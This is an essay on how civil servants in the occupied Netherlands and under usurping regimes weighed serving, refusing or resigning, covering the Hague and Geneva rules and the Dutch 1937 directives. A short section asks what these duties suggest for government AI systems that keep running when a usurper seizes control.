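# Civil servants under occupation and usurping regimes, and what their duties suggest for government AI

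## Officials who stay when power changes hands unlawfully

When a foreign army conquers a country, or a faction seizes its government in breach of the constitution, most officials are still in their posts the next morning. "Officials" here means everyone who does the state's work, including the head of a ministry, the clerk who keeps a town's population register and the operator of a power plant. Each of them has to decide whether to go on working, for whom, and at which tasks. Much of what lawyers and historians say about this decision draws on the countries that Germany occupied between 1940 and 1945. Governments have since begun to give some of officials' work to AI systems, which can also keep running when the people in charge change.

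The Netherlands in May 1940 is a clear example. German troops invaded on 10 May. The cabinet at once sent the foreign minister and the minister for the colonies abroad so that, according to *Escape to London*, the lawful government would still have a voice if the worst happened at home. Queen Wilhelmina left for England on a British destroyer on 13 May, and the remaining ministers went the same day. Supreme authority went to the commander of the army, General Henri Winkelman, who signed the surrender on 15 May. The ministries stayed open under their secretaries-general, the career officials whom the ministers had left to run them at their own discretion.

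Two weeks later, on 29 May, the German army transferred civilian authority to Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi who answered only to Hitler, according to Anne Frank House's *The Nazis assume power in the Netherlands*. As Reich Commissioner, he became the secretaries-general's superior. *Seyss-Inquart Reichskommissar van Nederland* states that he took up the post after they had promised him their cooperation. He held all the powers that Dutch law gave to government and parliament, and he left the Dutch authorities to carry out his orders.

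The secretaries-general attached conditions to their promise. In the first days of the occupation they told the Germans that they would cooperate as long as their instructions did not plainly go against Dutch interests, and that they would not serve a government of Dutch Nazis. They agreed to attend the ceremony on 29 May but declined the meal that followed, and they sent word that they would walk out if Seyss-Inquart criticised the Queen or accused the Netherlands of having worked with Britain and France.

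Seyss-Inquart then received them and gave his own terms. He was there to look after German interests, and he expected them, as good Dutchmen, to go on with their work. Anyone who disagreed with him should say so and, if it came to that, resign; he would make no difficulties. He would not tolerate an official who agreed with him and then sabotaged his work. The secretaries-general consulted Winkelman once more and stayed. (The account of this meeting comes from one of them, Max Hirschfeld, who gave it to a parliamentary inquiry after the war and had an interest in showing that the terms had been clear.)

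The European Holocaust Research Infrastructure's *General Introduction Part II*, which compares France, Belgium and the Netherlands, mentions three reasons why Dutch officials stayed in their posts under German occupation. Their own government had ordered them to remain and cooperate, as its confidential directives of 1937 had foreseen. The war had cut the country off from its overseas markets, leaving its economy dependent on Germany. Officials who left also created vacancies that the local fascist party could fill.

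### Occupation, usurpation and exile

The Netherlands was under occupation, meaning that a foreign army had effective control of the territory but did not gain sovereignty over it. In an annexation, the conqueror also claims sovereignty. On 18 May 1940 Germany declared the Belgian districts of Eupen, Malmedy and Moresnet part of the Reich, but it only occupied the rest of Belgium.

A usurping regime is a government that took power in breach of the constitution. This can happen without foreign troops, as in Rhodesia, a British colony governed by its white minority, where Ian Smith's cabinet declared independence without Britain's consent in November 1965 and kept governing. A foreign power can also install such a regime, as the Soviet Union tried to do in Finland in 1939 when it put the communist Otto Kuusinen at the head of a government in territory its troops had taken.

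A de facto authority is whatever body actually governs, lawfully or not. Seyss-Inquart's office was a de facto authority from the day it took over. Anton Mussert, the leader of the Dutch Nazi party, never headed one, because although the Germans eventually let him call himself Leader of the Dutch People, the ministries kept taking orders from Seyss-Inquart.

The opposite case is the government in exile, which has the legal right to govern but has lost its territory. The Dutch cabinet worked in London from 14 May 1940. Parliament could not meet, so the Queen and her ministers legislated by royal decree for a country they could reach only by radio and courier.

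An official in The Hague could therefore at least tell which government was lawful. This was much harder in France. Marshal Philippe Pétain became prime minister shortly before the armistice of June 1940 and stayed in the country. EHRI notes that he abolished the democratic system with the consent of a parliamentary majority. A French official who obeyed Pétain could believe he was following the lawful government's orders. Belgium fell between the two, since its ministers went into exile but its king stayed.

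### The courses open to an official

Serving, resigning and sabotage all came up in Seyss-Inquart's remarks to the secretaries-general. The full list is somewhat longer.

- Stay and serve. The official treats the new ruler's orders like those of the old one. The historian Gert Jan van Setten, whose doctoral research is the subject of NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023), found close cooperation of this kind in the Dutch civil service. He also found that a "staggering" number of the administrative measures from those years stayed in force after the war.
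- Stay and refuse some tasks. The official keeps the post but says openly that certain orders are out of the question. The secretaries-general did this in advance when they ruled out serving a government of Dutch Nazis.
- Stay and obstruct. Here the refusal is secret. Files go missing, letters wait for weeks, and somebody warns the people on a list.
- Resign. The official stops contributing and gives up all influence over what happens next, including over the choice of a successor.
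- Strike. Officials stop work together without giving up their posts. Tram drivers joined the strike of February 1941 in Amsterdam, a protest against the round-up of Jewish men, which German police put down by force.
- Join a rival administration. The official works for the lawful government's own organs, abroad or underground. Poland had the most developed example.

An official who refuses openly shows the ruler where the limit lies and sets an example colleagues can follow, but the ruler can dismiss or arrest that official the same day. Secret obstruction is safer while it stays hidden, but the official later has to show that ten months of slow work were deliberate resistance.

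Most officials had to choose more than once. The secretaries-general who set conditions in May 1940 had to decide again whenever Seyss-Inquart issued a decree that tested those conditions. EHRI records that most of the top Dutch officials who dealt directly with the occupier had resigned or lost their posts by early 1942, and that Seyss-Inquart filled the vacancies with pro-German figures. The same official could therefore take two or three of these courses in under two years.

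### Why the usurper needs them

Germany did not have enough people to run western Europe by itself. According to EHRI, the lack of staff and money was part of the reason the occupiers set up supervisory administrations in France, Belgium and the Netherlands and left daily business to local civil servants wherever they could. EHRI counts about 4,700 German policemen in 1942 in the Netherlands, a country of nearly nine million people, and some 1,800 in Belgium. France had about 7,400, alongside roughly 100,000 French policemen. Police are only one part of an administration, so these numbers indicate only an order of magnitude. But it is hard to see how forces of that size could also have collected the taxes, rationed the food and kept the registers.

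German planners understood that each local official who kept working in an occupied country was one fewer that Germany had to supply. In 1941 Werner Best, an expert on administration in the SS security service, wrote a paper for official use that ranked the ways of ruling another country by how much of the work the ruling power does itself. At the light end, as in Denmark, it sends an envoy and leaves the local government alone. Under a supervisory administration, as in the Netherlands, a small staff oversees the existing ministries and keeps some lawmaking to itself. Occupied Poland had a heavier form, in which Germans made up the government and Poles kept only certain tasks at the lowest level. In the heaviest form, which Best called colonial, the ruling power fills every post.

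The Germans governed the occupied Netherlands largely through its existing officials, which saved them from having to staff most of the administration themselves. Four German commissioners-general gave instructions to the Dutch ministries. One of them, Hans Fischböck, supervised finance, economic affairs, transport, social affairs and the post. Below the commissioners-general, according to Joods Monument's *Civil administration*, the system of government remained intact, and Nazi sympathisers replaced only a few of the senior officials.

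Hitler liked to cite British India, where he said 250,000 men governed 400 million. Richard Evans, who reviewed Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire* (2008) for the London Review of Books, observes that Hitler attributed this to racial superiority and never asked how the British managed it. Evans argues that the older empires lasted because they rested on collaboration and compromise. Germany instead ruled the east by force and turned away Ukrainians who had at first welcomed its troops. By February 1944, an aide in the German ministry for the occupied east was complaining that the occupiers had driven a friendly people into the woods as partisans within a year.

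This need for staff gives officials some bargaining power. In November 1942 Hanns Rauter, the head of the SS and police in the Netherlands, proposed to abolish the Dutch provinces and divide the country into five districts on the German pattern. Senior Dutch officials feared that this would tighten the Nazi hold on the country. They warned Seyss-Inquart of administrative chaos, and he shelved the plan. But such a warning works only on a ruler who wants the country to function. In Poland, Germany wanted land and labour more than an orderly state, and it pushed the Polish authorities aside. Officials also have this bargaining power mainly as a group, since a ruler who cannot replace a whole ministry can usually replace one clerk.

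A domestic usurper has no second civil service to bring in, and so depends on the existing one at least as heavily as a foreign occupier does. Soldiers matter most in the first hours. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some military commanders refused orders. Their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

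### AI systems in the same offices

As of late 2026, AI systems do some of the work that such officials do, though for the public this still mostly means answering questions. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that is meant to become the first stop for Americans who need a federal service. *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (New Vision, 2026) quotes him calling it a "reinvention" of government. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) explains that the site uses Google's AI to draw answers from more than 29,000 official sources. People can ask it about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and can upload documents. At launch it only gives information, but the government plans to have it support forms, applications and renewals from 2027.

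South Korea plans to use AI more extensively within its ministries. The interior ministry presented a strategy to the cabinet on 25 August 2026. *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입* (박, 2026) summarised it for the broadcaster KNN. The strategy offers the public round-the-clock AI advice on welfare, safety, tax, farming, and food and medicines. The tax adviser, for instance, explains deductions and filing deadlines. From 2027 a single "AI secretary" is to look for the services each person needs, so that people no longer have to find them and apply. Inside the government, a system called On-AI helps officials review legislation and draft reports, and the ministry aimed to extend it to 47 central ministries by December 2026. Officials can also build their own AI tools in a government laboratory.

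Armed forces also use AI systems. Forethought, a research organisation, cites reports that the AI model Claude was used in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in targeting against Iran.

These uses differ in how much the system does by itself. A chatbot that explains a pension form has far less power than an AI agent, which can take actions such as approving or stopping the pension. The American and Korean plans for 2027 would bring AI closer to the point where a person's application is acted on.

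Government AI systems keep running when the government falls. Each has a principal, the person or body whose instructions it is meant to follow, but in practice that can easily come to mean whoever holds the passwords, the servers and the contract with the supplier. A usurper who takes the ministry may therefore take control of its AI system too. In 1940 the Dutch secretaries-general had nineteen days between the invasion and the ceremony in The Hague, which they used to consult their general and set conditions. An AI system that nobody has prepared for a usurpation sets no conditions. It follows the first course on the list, stay and serve, without anyone having chosen it. Forethought fears that once such systems have replaced the staff, nobody will be left to refuse.

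Shutting everything down at the first sign of a coup is not obviously better. The Korean strategy also has AI send out weather and disaster warnings, in a service that covers 22 languages. People need those warnings under any government, and they still need to know when their tax is due and how to claim for a sick child. The open questions are whether such a system should continue all of its work after a coup, continue some of it, or stop, and who still has the right to instruct it.

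## What the law of occupation asks of local officials

Two treaties partly settle whose orders count for officials under a foreign occupation and which work has to go on. The Hague Regulations of 1907, annexed to a convention on land warfare that Germany had ratified, were in force when German troops entered the Netherlands. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, on the protection of civilians, was a response to the Second World War. Both place duties mainly on the occupier, restricting what it may demand from officials but leaving open most of what the officials themselves ought to do.

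### The Hague Regulations of 1907

Article 43 starts from the fact that the lawful government's power has passed into the occupier's hands. The occupier must then do what it can to restore and maintain public order and civil life, while respecting the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented". A tax inspector or registrar therefore goes on applying national law, and the occupier needs a reason for every change to it. (English versions often have "public order and safety", but the French original covers the whole social and commercial life of the country.)

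Lawyers have long disputed how strong that reason must be. In *Supreme Courts Under Nazi Occupation*, Venema (2022) describes an influential reading on which an occupier was "absolutely prevented" from respecting local law whenever military interests weighed against it. He cites a 1950 article by the American jurist Richard Baxter for this reading, and traces the argument back to the Prussian doctrine of military necessity. The wording about "civil life" comes from a declaration of 1874. States did much more by 1940, so the same words gave an occupier far more to regulate. Seyss-Inquart wanted to go further, and claimed the political task of guiding people in everything they did.

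The treaty created no body to check an occupier's decrees. Venema thinks this was probably because governments expected occupations to last only a few months, and because the most influential of them saw themselves as future occupiers. That left the task to the courts of the occupied country. The Dutch supreme court could either review German decrees, which would make it a judge of German policy, or apply them unchecked. In January 1942 it ruled that it had no power to review them.

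Article 45 forbids an occupier from forcing inhabitants to swear allegiance to it. Under Article 52, it may requisition goods and services from municipalities and inhabitants only for the needs of its army, in proportion to the country's resources, and on the authority of the local commander. It must pay cash for the goods where possible and otherwise give a receipt. The services may not oblige people to take part in military operations against their own country.

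None of these articles mentions officials. Governments discussed detailed drafts on officials in Brussels in 1874 and at The Hague in 1899, but left them out because Belgium objected. Only the preamble, reprinted in the casebook chapter *Belligerent Occupation*, covered such gaps. Under it, inhabitants keep the protection of established custom, "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience.

At first, German officials insisted that they respected these rules. According to Venema, the army included them in a manual of October 1939, and Germany initially meant to observe them strictly in the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), a collection and analysis of occupation decrees, Lemkin concluded that Germany did not respect the Hague limits and used law simply as a means of coercion. Both accounts can be true, because a decree can be correct in form and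 still go well beyond what article 43 allows. The German administration published more than 800 ordinances in its Dutch gazette. Lemkin's collection also contains decrees issued by the Dutch and Belgian secretaries-general, so people received some of the occupation's laws under the names of their own officials.

### The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared early drafts of the convention, wrote an article-by-article commentary on it in 1958 and completed a new one in 2025. The ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025) argues that better compliance begins with "a clear and shared understanding of what the rules mean". Just Security points out that many of the articles protect only "protected persons". Some of those articles apply only in occupied territory. Under article 4, protected persons are people in the hands of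 a warring party or occupier whose nationality they do not have. Local officials in an occupied country normally qualify.

Article 47 bars an occupier from taking away these people's rights by changing the country's institutions, making an agreement with its authorities or annexing it. During the Second World War, authorities in occupied countries gave in to pressure and tolerated the deportation or forced enlistment of their own people. Under article 47, officials cannot make a deportation lawful by signing an agreement that allows it.

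**Article 51** governs forced work. An occupier may not compel anyone to serve in its armed or auxiliary forces, or use pressure or propaganda to get volunteers. It may compel adults over eighteen to do other work, but only work that is necessary for one of these purposes:

- the needs of the army of occupation;
- public utility services, such as water, gas and electricity;
- the feeding, sheltering, clothing, transport or health of the population.

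An occupier may compel people to work only inside the occupied territory, at a fair wage and, where possible, in their usual workplace. It may not oblige them to take part in military operations. In 1958 the Red Cross interpreted the occupying army's "needs" as its upkeep, so an occupier could requisition people to repair roads or lay telephone lines but not to dig trenches or build air bases. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a repaired railway can carry both flour and ammunition.

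**Article 54**, which Belgium proposed, deals directly with officials. The occupier may not change the status of officials or judges, nor may it punish, coerce or discriminate against them if they "abstain from fulfilling their functions for reasons of conscience". This is essentially a right to resign safely. For example, the occupier may not imprison or fine a judge who resigns because they can no longer in good conscience apply its decrees.

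Article 54 leaves the occupier two powers. The first is to remove officials from their posts. In the Red Cross's 1958 reading, the occupier may do this for its own reasons, whatever the official's duties. It can therefore replace an official with a more willing one without breaking the article. The second is the power under article 51 to compel necessary work. The Red Cross considered that the occupier could refuse the resignation of someone in the water or electricity service and requisition that person instead, so the officials whose work most plainly serves the population have the weakest right to leave.

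Article 56 requires the occupier to maintain hospitals and public health "with the co-operation of national and local authorities", and to let medical staff do their work. The country's own services keep the main responsibility, and where they can cope, the occupier only has to avoid interfering with them.

**Article 64** keeps the country's criminal law and courts in place. The occupier may suspend or repeal a criminal law that threatens its security or prevents it from applying the convention. It may also make its own rules where they are essential to carrying out the convention, governing the territory in an orderly way, or protecting its forces and administration. If the judges resign, it may set up other courts, but these must apply the territory's criminal law. The Red Cross held that the rest of the law, including civil law, stays in force on the same principle.

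### Whether officials owe the occupier obedience

An occupier cannot demand an oath from local officials, but it still gives them orders. Lawyers disagree about whether officials have a legal duty to obey or only face consequences if they refuse.

The older view was that inhabitants have a duty to obey the occupier. *Law of Belligerent Occupation*, an American army legal text, has a chapter on the inhabitants' "duty of obedience", followed by others on "war treason" and "war rebellion", terms that suggest people who act against an occupier are betraying it. The usual justification is that people owe obedience in return for the occupier keeping order and leaving private life alone as far as it can. *Authority of the Occupying Power over Inhabitants* (2021), which reprints a section of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, still calls it the inhabitants' duty to carry on their ordinary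 pursuits and behave peacefully. The Red Cross also wrote in 1958 that officials owe the occupier obedience, though it added that this does not cancel their allegiance to their own country.

Baxter's 1950 article challenged the idea that international law imposes a duty to obey an occupier, and later writers have built on it. In a legal analysis of the use of force in Gaza, Longobardo (2023) cites Baxter and considers it now clear that the law of occupation imposes no such duty. He relies on article 45 of the Hague Regulations and article 68 of the Geneva Convention. Under article 68, a court may not sentence a protected person to death unless someone has pointed out to it that the accused owes the occupier no allegiance.

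These two articles do not quite settle the matter. Both concern allegiance, and people can have a duty to obey without owing loyalty, as tourists do under local traffic law. Baxter's side has a stronger argument in the fact that neither treaty states a duty to obey, although both set out the occupier's duties in detail. Longobardo also recognises article 43 as a counterweight. Because it requires the occupier to maintain public order, the occupier may suppress resistance even though international law does not forbid people to resist.

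In practice both sides accept that the occupier may dismiss an official who ignores its orders and may punish breaches of valid decrees. Their disagreement matters more after the occupation ends. An official who carried out an occupier's order can then plead that international law required it, but only if officials had a legal duty to obey. If they were merely subject to the occupier's power, the official has to defend obeying as a matter of prudence. The view that officials had no legal duty to obey fits the text better, and it is also consistent with article 54, under which they may decide for themselves when to stop.

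None of these rules depends on whether the occupier had a right to go to war. *Revisiting the Ethics of Military Occupation* (2014) argues on moral grounds, too, that just and unjust occupiers should have the same standing. Other philosophers reply that nobody can judge the conduct of an occupation separately from the occupation itself. If they are right, it is hard to see what moral duty a Dutch clerk could have owed Seyss-Inquart, whatever the Hague Regulations provided.

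### A registry clerk and a list

A registry clerk under occupation has good reasons to stay at work. Article 50 of the Geneva Convention requires the occupier to help with the registration of children's parentage, and people cannot marry, inherit or prove their age without a working registry. In 1958 the Red Cross named registry staff, along with mayors, police officers and judges, among those with a moral duty to remain at their posts. It reasoned that the non-political nature of their work would generally remove any scruples. That seems a strange thing to have written so soon after the war, since an occupier could order the same clerk to list every resident who belongs to a religious minority.

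The occupier may not use the list to persecute anyone. Article 27 forbids adverse distinctions based on race, religion or political opinion, and article 49 forbids deportation. The occupier also may not compel the clerk to compile a list for such a purpose, since that is not among the kinds of work article 51 allows. But the order does not have to state its purpose. An occupier could say that it wants the names to arrange special rations, which would count as work to feed the population, or that it needs them for security. The clerk cannot rely on any court or neutral office to rule on the order before the deadline.

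The clerk can invoke article 54 and stop work. The article may not cover a clerk who refuses only this task and wants to go on registering births, because the Red Cross understood it as a right to resign. In any case, the occupier may dismiss the clerk and give the job to somebody else, who would still have the card index. If the clerk removes or falsifies cards, article 54 gives no protection, and the occupier can prosecute under its own decrees.

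A federation of senior police officers noticed a similar problem soon after the convention was adopted. It drafted a declaration under which an occupier could not require police to search for, question or arrest people on grounds of race, religion or political conviction, unless those people had expressed their beliefs through unlawful violence. The declaration is much closer to what the clerk needs, because it names the forbidden tasks and lets the officer refuse them without resigning. But it was only a proposal and covered only the police.

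So the law protects the clerk's conscience better than it protects the people on the list. It also does not release the clerk from allegiance to the lawful government. That government can give its officials instructions, as the Dutch government did in 1937 when it adapted the Hague rules, and it can prosecute them for what they did under occupation, as Ukraine has done.

### A Dutch appeal to article 43

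Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the Dutch interior ministry, tried to use the Hague rules on behalf of the country's Jews. EHRI's *Concept letter by the Dutch Secretary-general of the Interior to Reichskommissar* contains the letter he drafted to Seyss-Inquart on 11 March 1942. The Germans were moving Jews from Zaandam, Hilversum and Arnhem to Amsterdam. Frederiks had asked Rauter, the SS and police chief, whether the same would happen elsewhere and what the Germans intended to do with the Jews. He learned that German and Dutch authorities would no longer discuss the subject and that he was not to interfere, on the grounds that the occupier did not regard Jews as Dutch.

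He answered with a legal argument. Jews had lived in the Netherlands as aliens, under the protection of princes, until the French Revolution brought them equal rights. Those who met the requirements of the nationality law of 12 December 1892 were Dutch, with all the accompanying rights. The occupier had not changed that law, and the Hague rules allowed it to do so only in a case of absolute necessity. Until it did, it had to respect the law as it stood.

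This was a good use of article 43. Venema notes that the article restricts an occupier's right to change the law formally but doesn't mention disregarding it, which is what Rauter was doing. Frederiks argued that the duty to respect the law covers both. The obvious weakness in his argument was that Germany could issue a decree taking away the Jews' nationality, and the dispute would then depend on "absolute necessity", which the occupier judged for itself.

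Frederiks asked for very little in the rest of the letter. Before making any legal point, he wrote "I will have to obey the order issued". He expressed "grave misgivings" and appealed to Seyss-Inquart one last time, but he did not threaten to resign or name any task that his ministry would refuse. He conceded that there was a "factual difference" between Jews and other Dutch people, and warned that the measures were damaging the population's relations with the occupier. Before raising the matter with Seyss-Inquart, he sent the draft to a senior German official who had offered to advise him and asked for that official's opinion. Deportations from the Netherlands to Auschwitz began four months later.

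An occupier that had already decided to ignore the law had nothing to fear from a letter that opened by promising obedience. The secretaries-general had attached conditions to their work in May 1940, but by March 1942 Frederiks no longer did. Without such conditions, he could cite article 43 but had no way to press the occupier to follow it.

### Usurpers without a foreign army

The law of occupation does not apply to a purely domestic usurper. Without a foreign army there is no occupation, and the ruler's own nationals are not protected persons. If a coup leads to civil war, article 3 of the convention forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper trial. But it does not give officials a right to abstain from their work or otherwise limit the tasks a ruler may assign them.

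If a foreign power installs a regime in a country it occupies, however, article 47 keeps the convention in force whatever the new government calls itself or agrees to. An occupier today could not avoid its duties by putting a local politician in charge, as the Soviet Union did with Kuusinen.

In Rhodesia, by contrast, an official who stopped work for reasons of conscience in November 1965 could not invoke article 54. The official's legal position depended on the colony's constitution, Britain's instructions and whatever the courts later decided about the regime's acts.

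## The Dutch directives of 1937 and the test of benefit

The treaties left each government free to tell its officials in advance how to behave under an occupier. The Dutch cabinet did so in May 1937, when it approved secret directives (*Aanwijzingen*) in case of an enemy invasion. Their central rule, the benefit test, was that officials should stay at work unless staying helped the occupier much more than it helped the population.

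### Origins in the First World War

The Netherlands was neutral in the First World War, but its officials could not be sure it would stay that way. Romijn (2003), in *'Boosaardig bestuur'*, describes how the mayor of Harlingen, a port in Friesland, expected a German landing in the summer of 1914. The mayor told the Queen's Commissioner, the head of the province, that he would stay at his post, refuse to cooperate with an occupier and die for it if necessary. The Commissioner was alarmed, because German troops in Belgium were executing civilian hostages, including mayors. He replied that the mayor must not endanger himself or the townspeople.

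The Commissioner also asked the government for a rule, which followed roughly two years later. Officials were to stop work only when the foreign authority made it impossible to work in a way that was both "honourable" and useful to the inhabitants. This gave a clerk whose work was useful but shameful a reason to leave, whereas under the 1937 benefit test only usefulness counted.

An interdepartmental committee drafted the directives. De Jong writes in *Koninkrijk deel 04 eerste helft*, part of his multi-volume history of the Netherlands in the Second World War, that all its members had lived through the First World War. The occupation of Belgium had angered the Dutch most at that time. Germany had deported Belgian workers to Germany and had tried to break up the Belgian state through its policy in Flanders. The judges of Belgium's highest court had stopped work in protest in 1918. Meanwhile,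 the Belgian king and his ministers had gone on governing from a strip of land that Germany never took.

The committee expected a similar situation in the Netherlands, with part of the country occupied and at least the west still free. The cabinet approved the committee's text without much discussion.

### What the directives required

The directives had 31 articles and applied to the staff of the ministries, provinces, municipalities and water boards, and to railway and tramway workers. Officials were to stay at their posts, tell people how to behave towards the enemy, and protest if the enemy broke international law. They were to remember that the Dutch government remained the lawful authority even while the occupier exercised its powers. Neither they nor the population were to commit hostile acts.

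The directives allowed people to provide personal services that met the needs of the occupying army, which the Hague Regulations permitted. Any other work for the occupier was treason, and people had to refuse it whatever the consequences. If invading troops tried to force someone to act as a guide, that person had to choose "death or torture" over helping them. The committee had in mind an occupation in which the Dutch army was still fighting in the next province, which makes this severity easier to understand.

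Two of the articles, both quoted by Bakker (2020) in *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering*, concerned the occupier's treatment of the population. Article 7 repeated that the Hague Regulations forbid murder and plunder and require respect for family honour, religious belief and worship. Article 20 banned evacuations that amounted to fairly large-scale deportation, if the aim was to punish or coerce people or to put them to work elsewhere. When the Germans began calling up Jews for deportation in July 1942, they falsely claimed to be sending them to work in Germany, which article 20 also prohibited.

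After the war, officials often argued that the directives had not foreseen measures against Jews. Bakker rejects this, because the directives concerned the whole population. He is clearly right about deportation, but earlier steps such as registration are harder to judge. Registering Jews did not in itself involve killing, robbing or moving anyone, so an official looking for guidance would have had to rely mostly on the benefit test.

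### Two versions of the test

The general rule, in Article 1, was that officials should stay in their posts in the interest of the population and do their work as well as possible. This duty lapsed if staying would benefit the enemy "much more" than their own population. The first half of this rule became the most quoted part of the directives, since most officials stayed.

The last chapter set a lower threshold for leaving. Officials' work also served the occupier, but according to the chapter this was generally a smaller disadvantage than the harm to the population if the country's own administration stopped working. But an official had to leave if the services to the enemy could be considered "greater" than the usefulness of staying.

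Under the last chapter, an official had to leave if staying would benefit the enemy more than the population. Under article 1, the official had to leave only if the benefit to the enemy was much greater, and the directives did not specify how much greater. Suppose the threshold was twice the benefit to the population. If staying benefited the enemy 1.5 times as much as the population, the official would have to leave under the last chapter but stay under article 1, so anyone who wanted to stay could cite article 1.

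### An invented example

Both versions depend on what goes into P and E. Imagine a town of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom belong to a minority. One official runs both the population register and food rationing. If she stays for a year, each of the other 99,000 residents gains 2 units, or 198,000 in total. But she also has to give the occupier a list of the minority, all of whom are then killed. If each death counts as a loss of 100 units, the deaths total 100,000, and the population as a whole still gains 98,000. The occupier gains 150,000 units from her work. Suppose that "much more" means more than twice as much.

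| What the official compares | Population's gain | Occupier's gain | Last chapter | Article 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Staying for a year or closing the office, counting everyone | 98,000 | 150,000 | Leave | Stay |
| The same, leaving out the minority | 198,000 | 150,000 | Stay | Stay |
| The first month only, before the occupier uses the list | 16,500 | 12,500 | Stay | Stay |
| Staying for a year or handing over to a slower successor | −10,200 | 30,000 | Leave | Leave |

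In the last row, a successor would run rationing nine-tenths as well as she does, so the majority gains only 19,800 units if she stays. But the successor would take longer to compile the list, and 300 people would escape in the meantime. Those people lose 30,000 units if she stays, which leaves the population as a whole 10,200 units worse off. The occupier gains 30,000 units from her greater experience.

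In the first row, the population benefits overall, so under article 1 the official stays in her post, even though her work destroys the minority. Giving each death a higher value does not solve the problem. Above 198 units per death, the population would have a net loss, but a larger town with the same minority could have a net gain again. As long as the test adds up everyone's gains and losses, enough small benefits to the majority can outweigh any number of deaths. A ban on making the list would protect the minority whatever the size of the town. The directives did contain absolute bans, but the strictest protected the Dutch army.

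The directives referred to the population as a whole, but in practice officials divided it into groups. Bakker argues in *Boekhouders van de Holocaust* that the Dutch administration under the secretaries-general sacrificed the Jews step by step to preserve itself, and that it saw its survival as a national interest that outweighed the interests of a minority. This corresponds to the second row of the table. Officials could have done this without wishing the Jews any harm, by leaving them out when they considered what was good for the country.

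**Over what period.** The test gives the wrong answer in the third row because the harm comes after the month in which the official applies it. The committee had little reason to worry about this because, as Romijn points out, the directives assumed a military occupation with occasional breaches of the law. They did not anticipate an occupier systematically working towards a political revolution. An official can reasonably judge each order by itself when breaches are isolated, but if they are steps in a plan, the official has to guess where it leads, and the early steps usually look harmless.

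The last chapter justified staying by the harm that would follow if the country's own administration stopped working. That comparison makes sense for the civil service as a whole, but when a single official resigns, somebody else usually takes over. Comparing the official with a successor favours leaving if the successor would be slower at harmful work, as in the example, and staying if the successor would be more willing to do it.

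The test left the decision to each official. De Jong admits that this constant weighing would have been difficult, but thinks it at least made clear that officials must not carry on automatically. The test also left officials without anyone to consult. De Jong (1969), in *Het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden in de Tweede Wereldoorlog*, gives the example of a provincial food commissioner who cannot reach his minister when the Germans order him to hand over an unfairly large share of the potato harvest.

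The Queen's Commissioners had foreseen this problem. In December 1939 one of them asked the interior minister to give the Commissioners powers to act as a central authority in their provinces during an occupation. The cabinet refused more than two months later, replying that the proposal was unconstitutional and that under international law the occupier would exercise central authority. De Jong thinks this missed the point, because the Commissioners only wanted to direct Dutch officials who were themselves under German control. The government offered to tell officials to "seek contact" with their Commissioner if they had difficulties, but did not oblige them to follow the Commissioner's advice.

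Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, believed that a junior official who objected to an order should let a superior take responsibility for it. This left the decision to people who had their own reasons for staying. Koopmans's *Bureaucratisch gedrag in een ministerloos tijdperk (1940-1942)* (1969) shows that senior officials at the ministry of social affairs had spent the 1930s frustrated by governments that did little about unemployment. Robert Verwey, who ran the ministry from August 1940, reportedly called the occupation a fine opportunity to improve social legislation without a minister or parliament to object. An official who sees an occupation this way will easily overestimate the benefit of staying.

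### Whether every service helps the occupier

Almost any useful work in an occupied country also helps the occupier in some way. A clerk who keeps rationing fair helps prevent food riots that the occupier would need police to put down. A doctor keeps people fit for work in factories that supply the occupier's army. Counting all such help makes E so large that nearly every official should leave, while counting only direct military help keeps it so small that nearly everyone should stay.

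On 31 May 1940, three weeks after the invasion, the secretaries-general agreed in principle not to cooperate in "purely military" acts. They immediately added in their minutes that such acts were hard to distinguish sharply from others.

The directives already allowed for the fact that officials' work served the occupier, which is why they instructed officials to weigh the benefits instead of forbidding all help. The objection also applies only to services that the occupier would otherwise have provided, since only those free its resources. Local officials who feed a town that Germany would have let go hungry save Germany no food or staff, but local railwaymen who run a railway that Germany needs for its troops save it from having to send its own. E therefore depends on what the occupier would do without local help, which officials could only estimate.

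The test is still not a practical guide, because two conscientious officials could do the same work and disagree about E by a factor of ten. They would agree much more easily on whether a task was on a list of forbidden tasks.

### Why the directives had little effect

The government printed the directives, marked them secret and sent them in spring 1938 to the ministries, the Queen's Commissioners and the mayors of the country's 1,054 municipalities. Most recipients filed them away. The director of the railways probably received a copy, but he retired that year and did not mention it to his successor. The supreme court received only an extract. De Jong suggests this may have been because the committee expected The Hague, where the court sat, to remain free.

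None of the ministers who had approved the directives were in the cabinet in May 1940, and the cabinet had no secretariat to remind it of earlier decisions. Pieter Gerbrandy, the justice minister, admitted after the war that he had not known about them. A colleague thought he remembered the cabinet discussing them a few times, but De Jong found no sign that ministers had felt any need to consider their contents. In February 1940 the government promised to issue similar guidance to the public "shortly", but it had not done so when the Germans invaded.

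The mayors' use of the directives varied widely. On 15 May 1940 the mayor of Utrecht used them to instruct the heads of all the city's services. Nobody in Amsterdam's town hall thought of them. The mayor of The Hague saw them only after some time, agreed with them and did not pass them on. The town clerk of Wisch, a municipality in the east, found them in a secret compartment at the end of July.

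Belgium also expected its officials to stay at their posts in wartime, and set out their duties in a law of 5 March 1935. The law was published, so Belgian officials could read it before the war, whereas most Dutch officials depended on a superior to remember a secret booklet.

Poor distribution explains only part of the failure. The secretaries-general knew the directives from the start. In early June 1940 their chairman, Aarnout Snouck Hurgronje, said that they should remind municipalities to use the directives as guidelines, and several ministries then checked whether enough copies were in circulation. At the ministry responsible for public works, almost everyone in a position to judge such matters had a copy, although nobody checked whether the railway management did. The finance ministry also distributed the directives fairly widely, but after a few months its head of taxation put his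 copy in a drawer because it did not help with the problems he faced. Frederiks later wrote that the secretaries-general had to work out their course from nothing.

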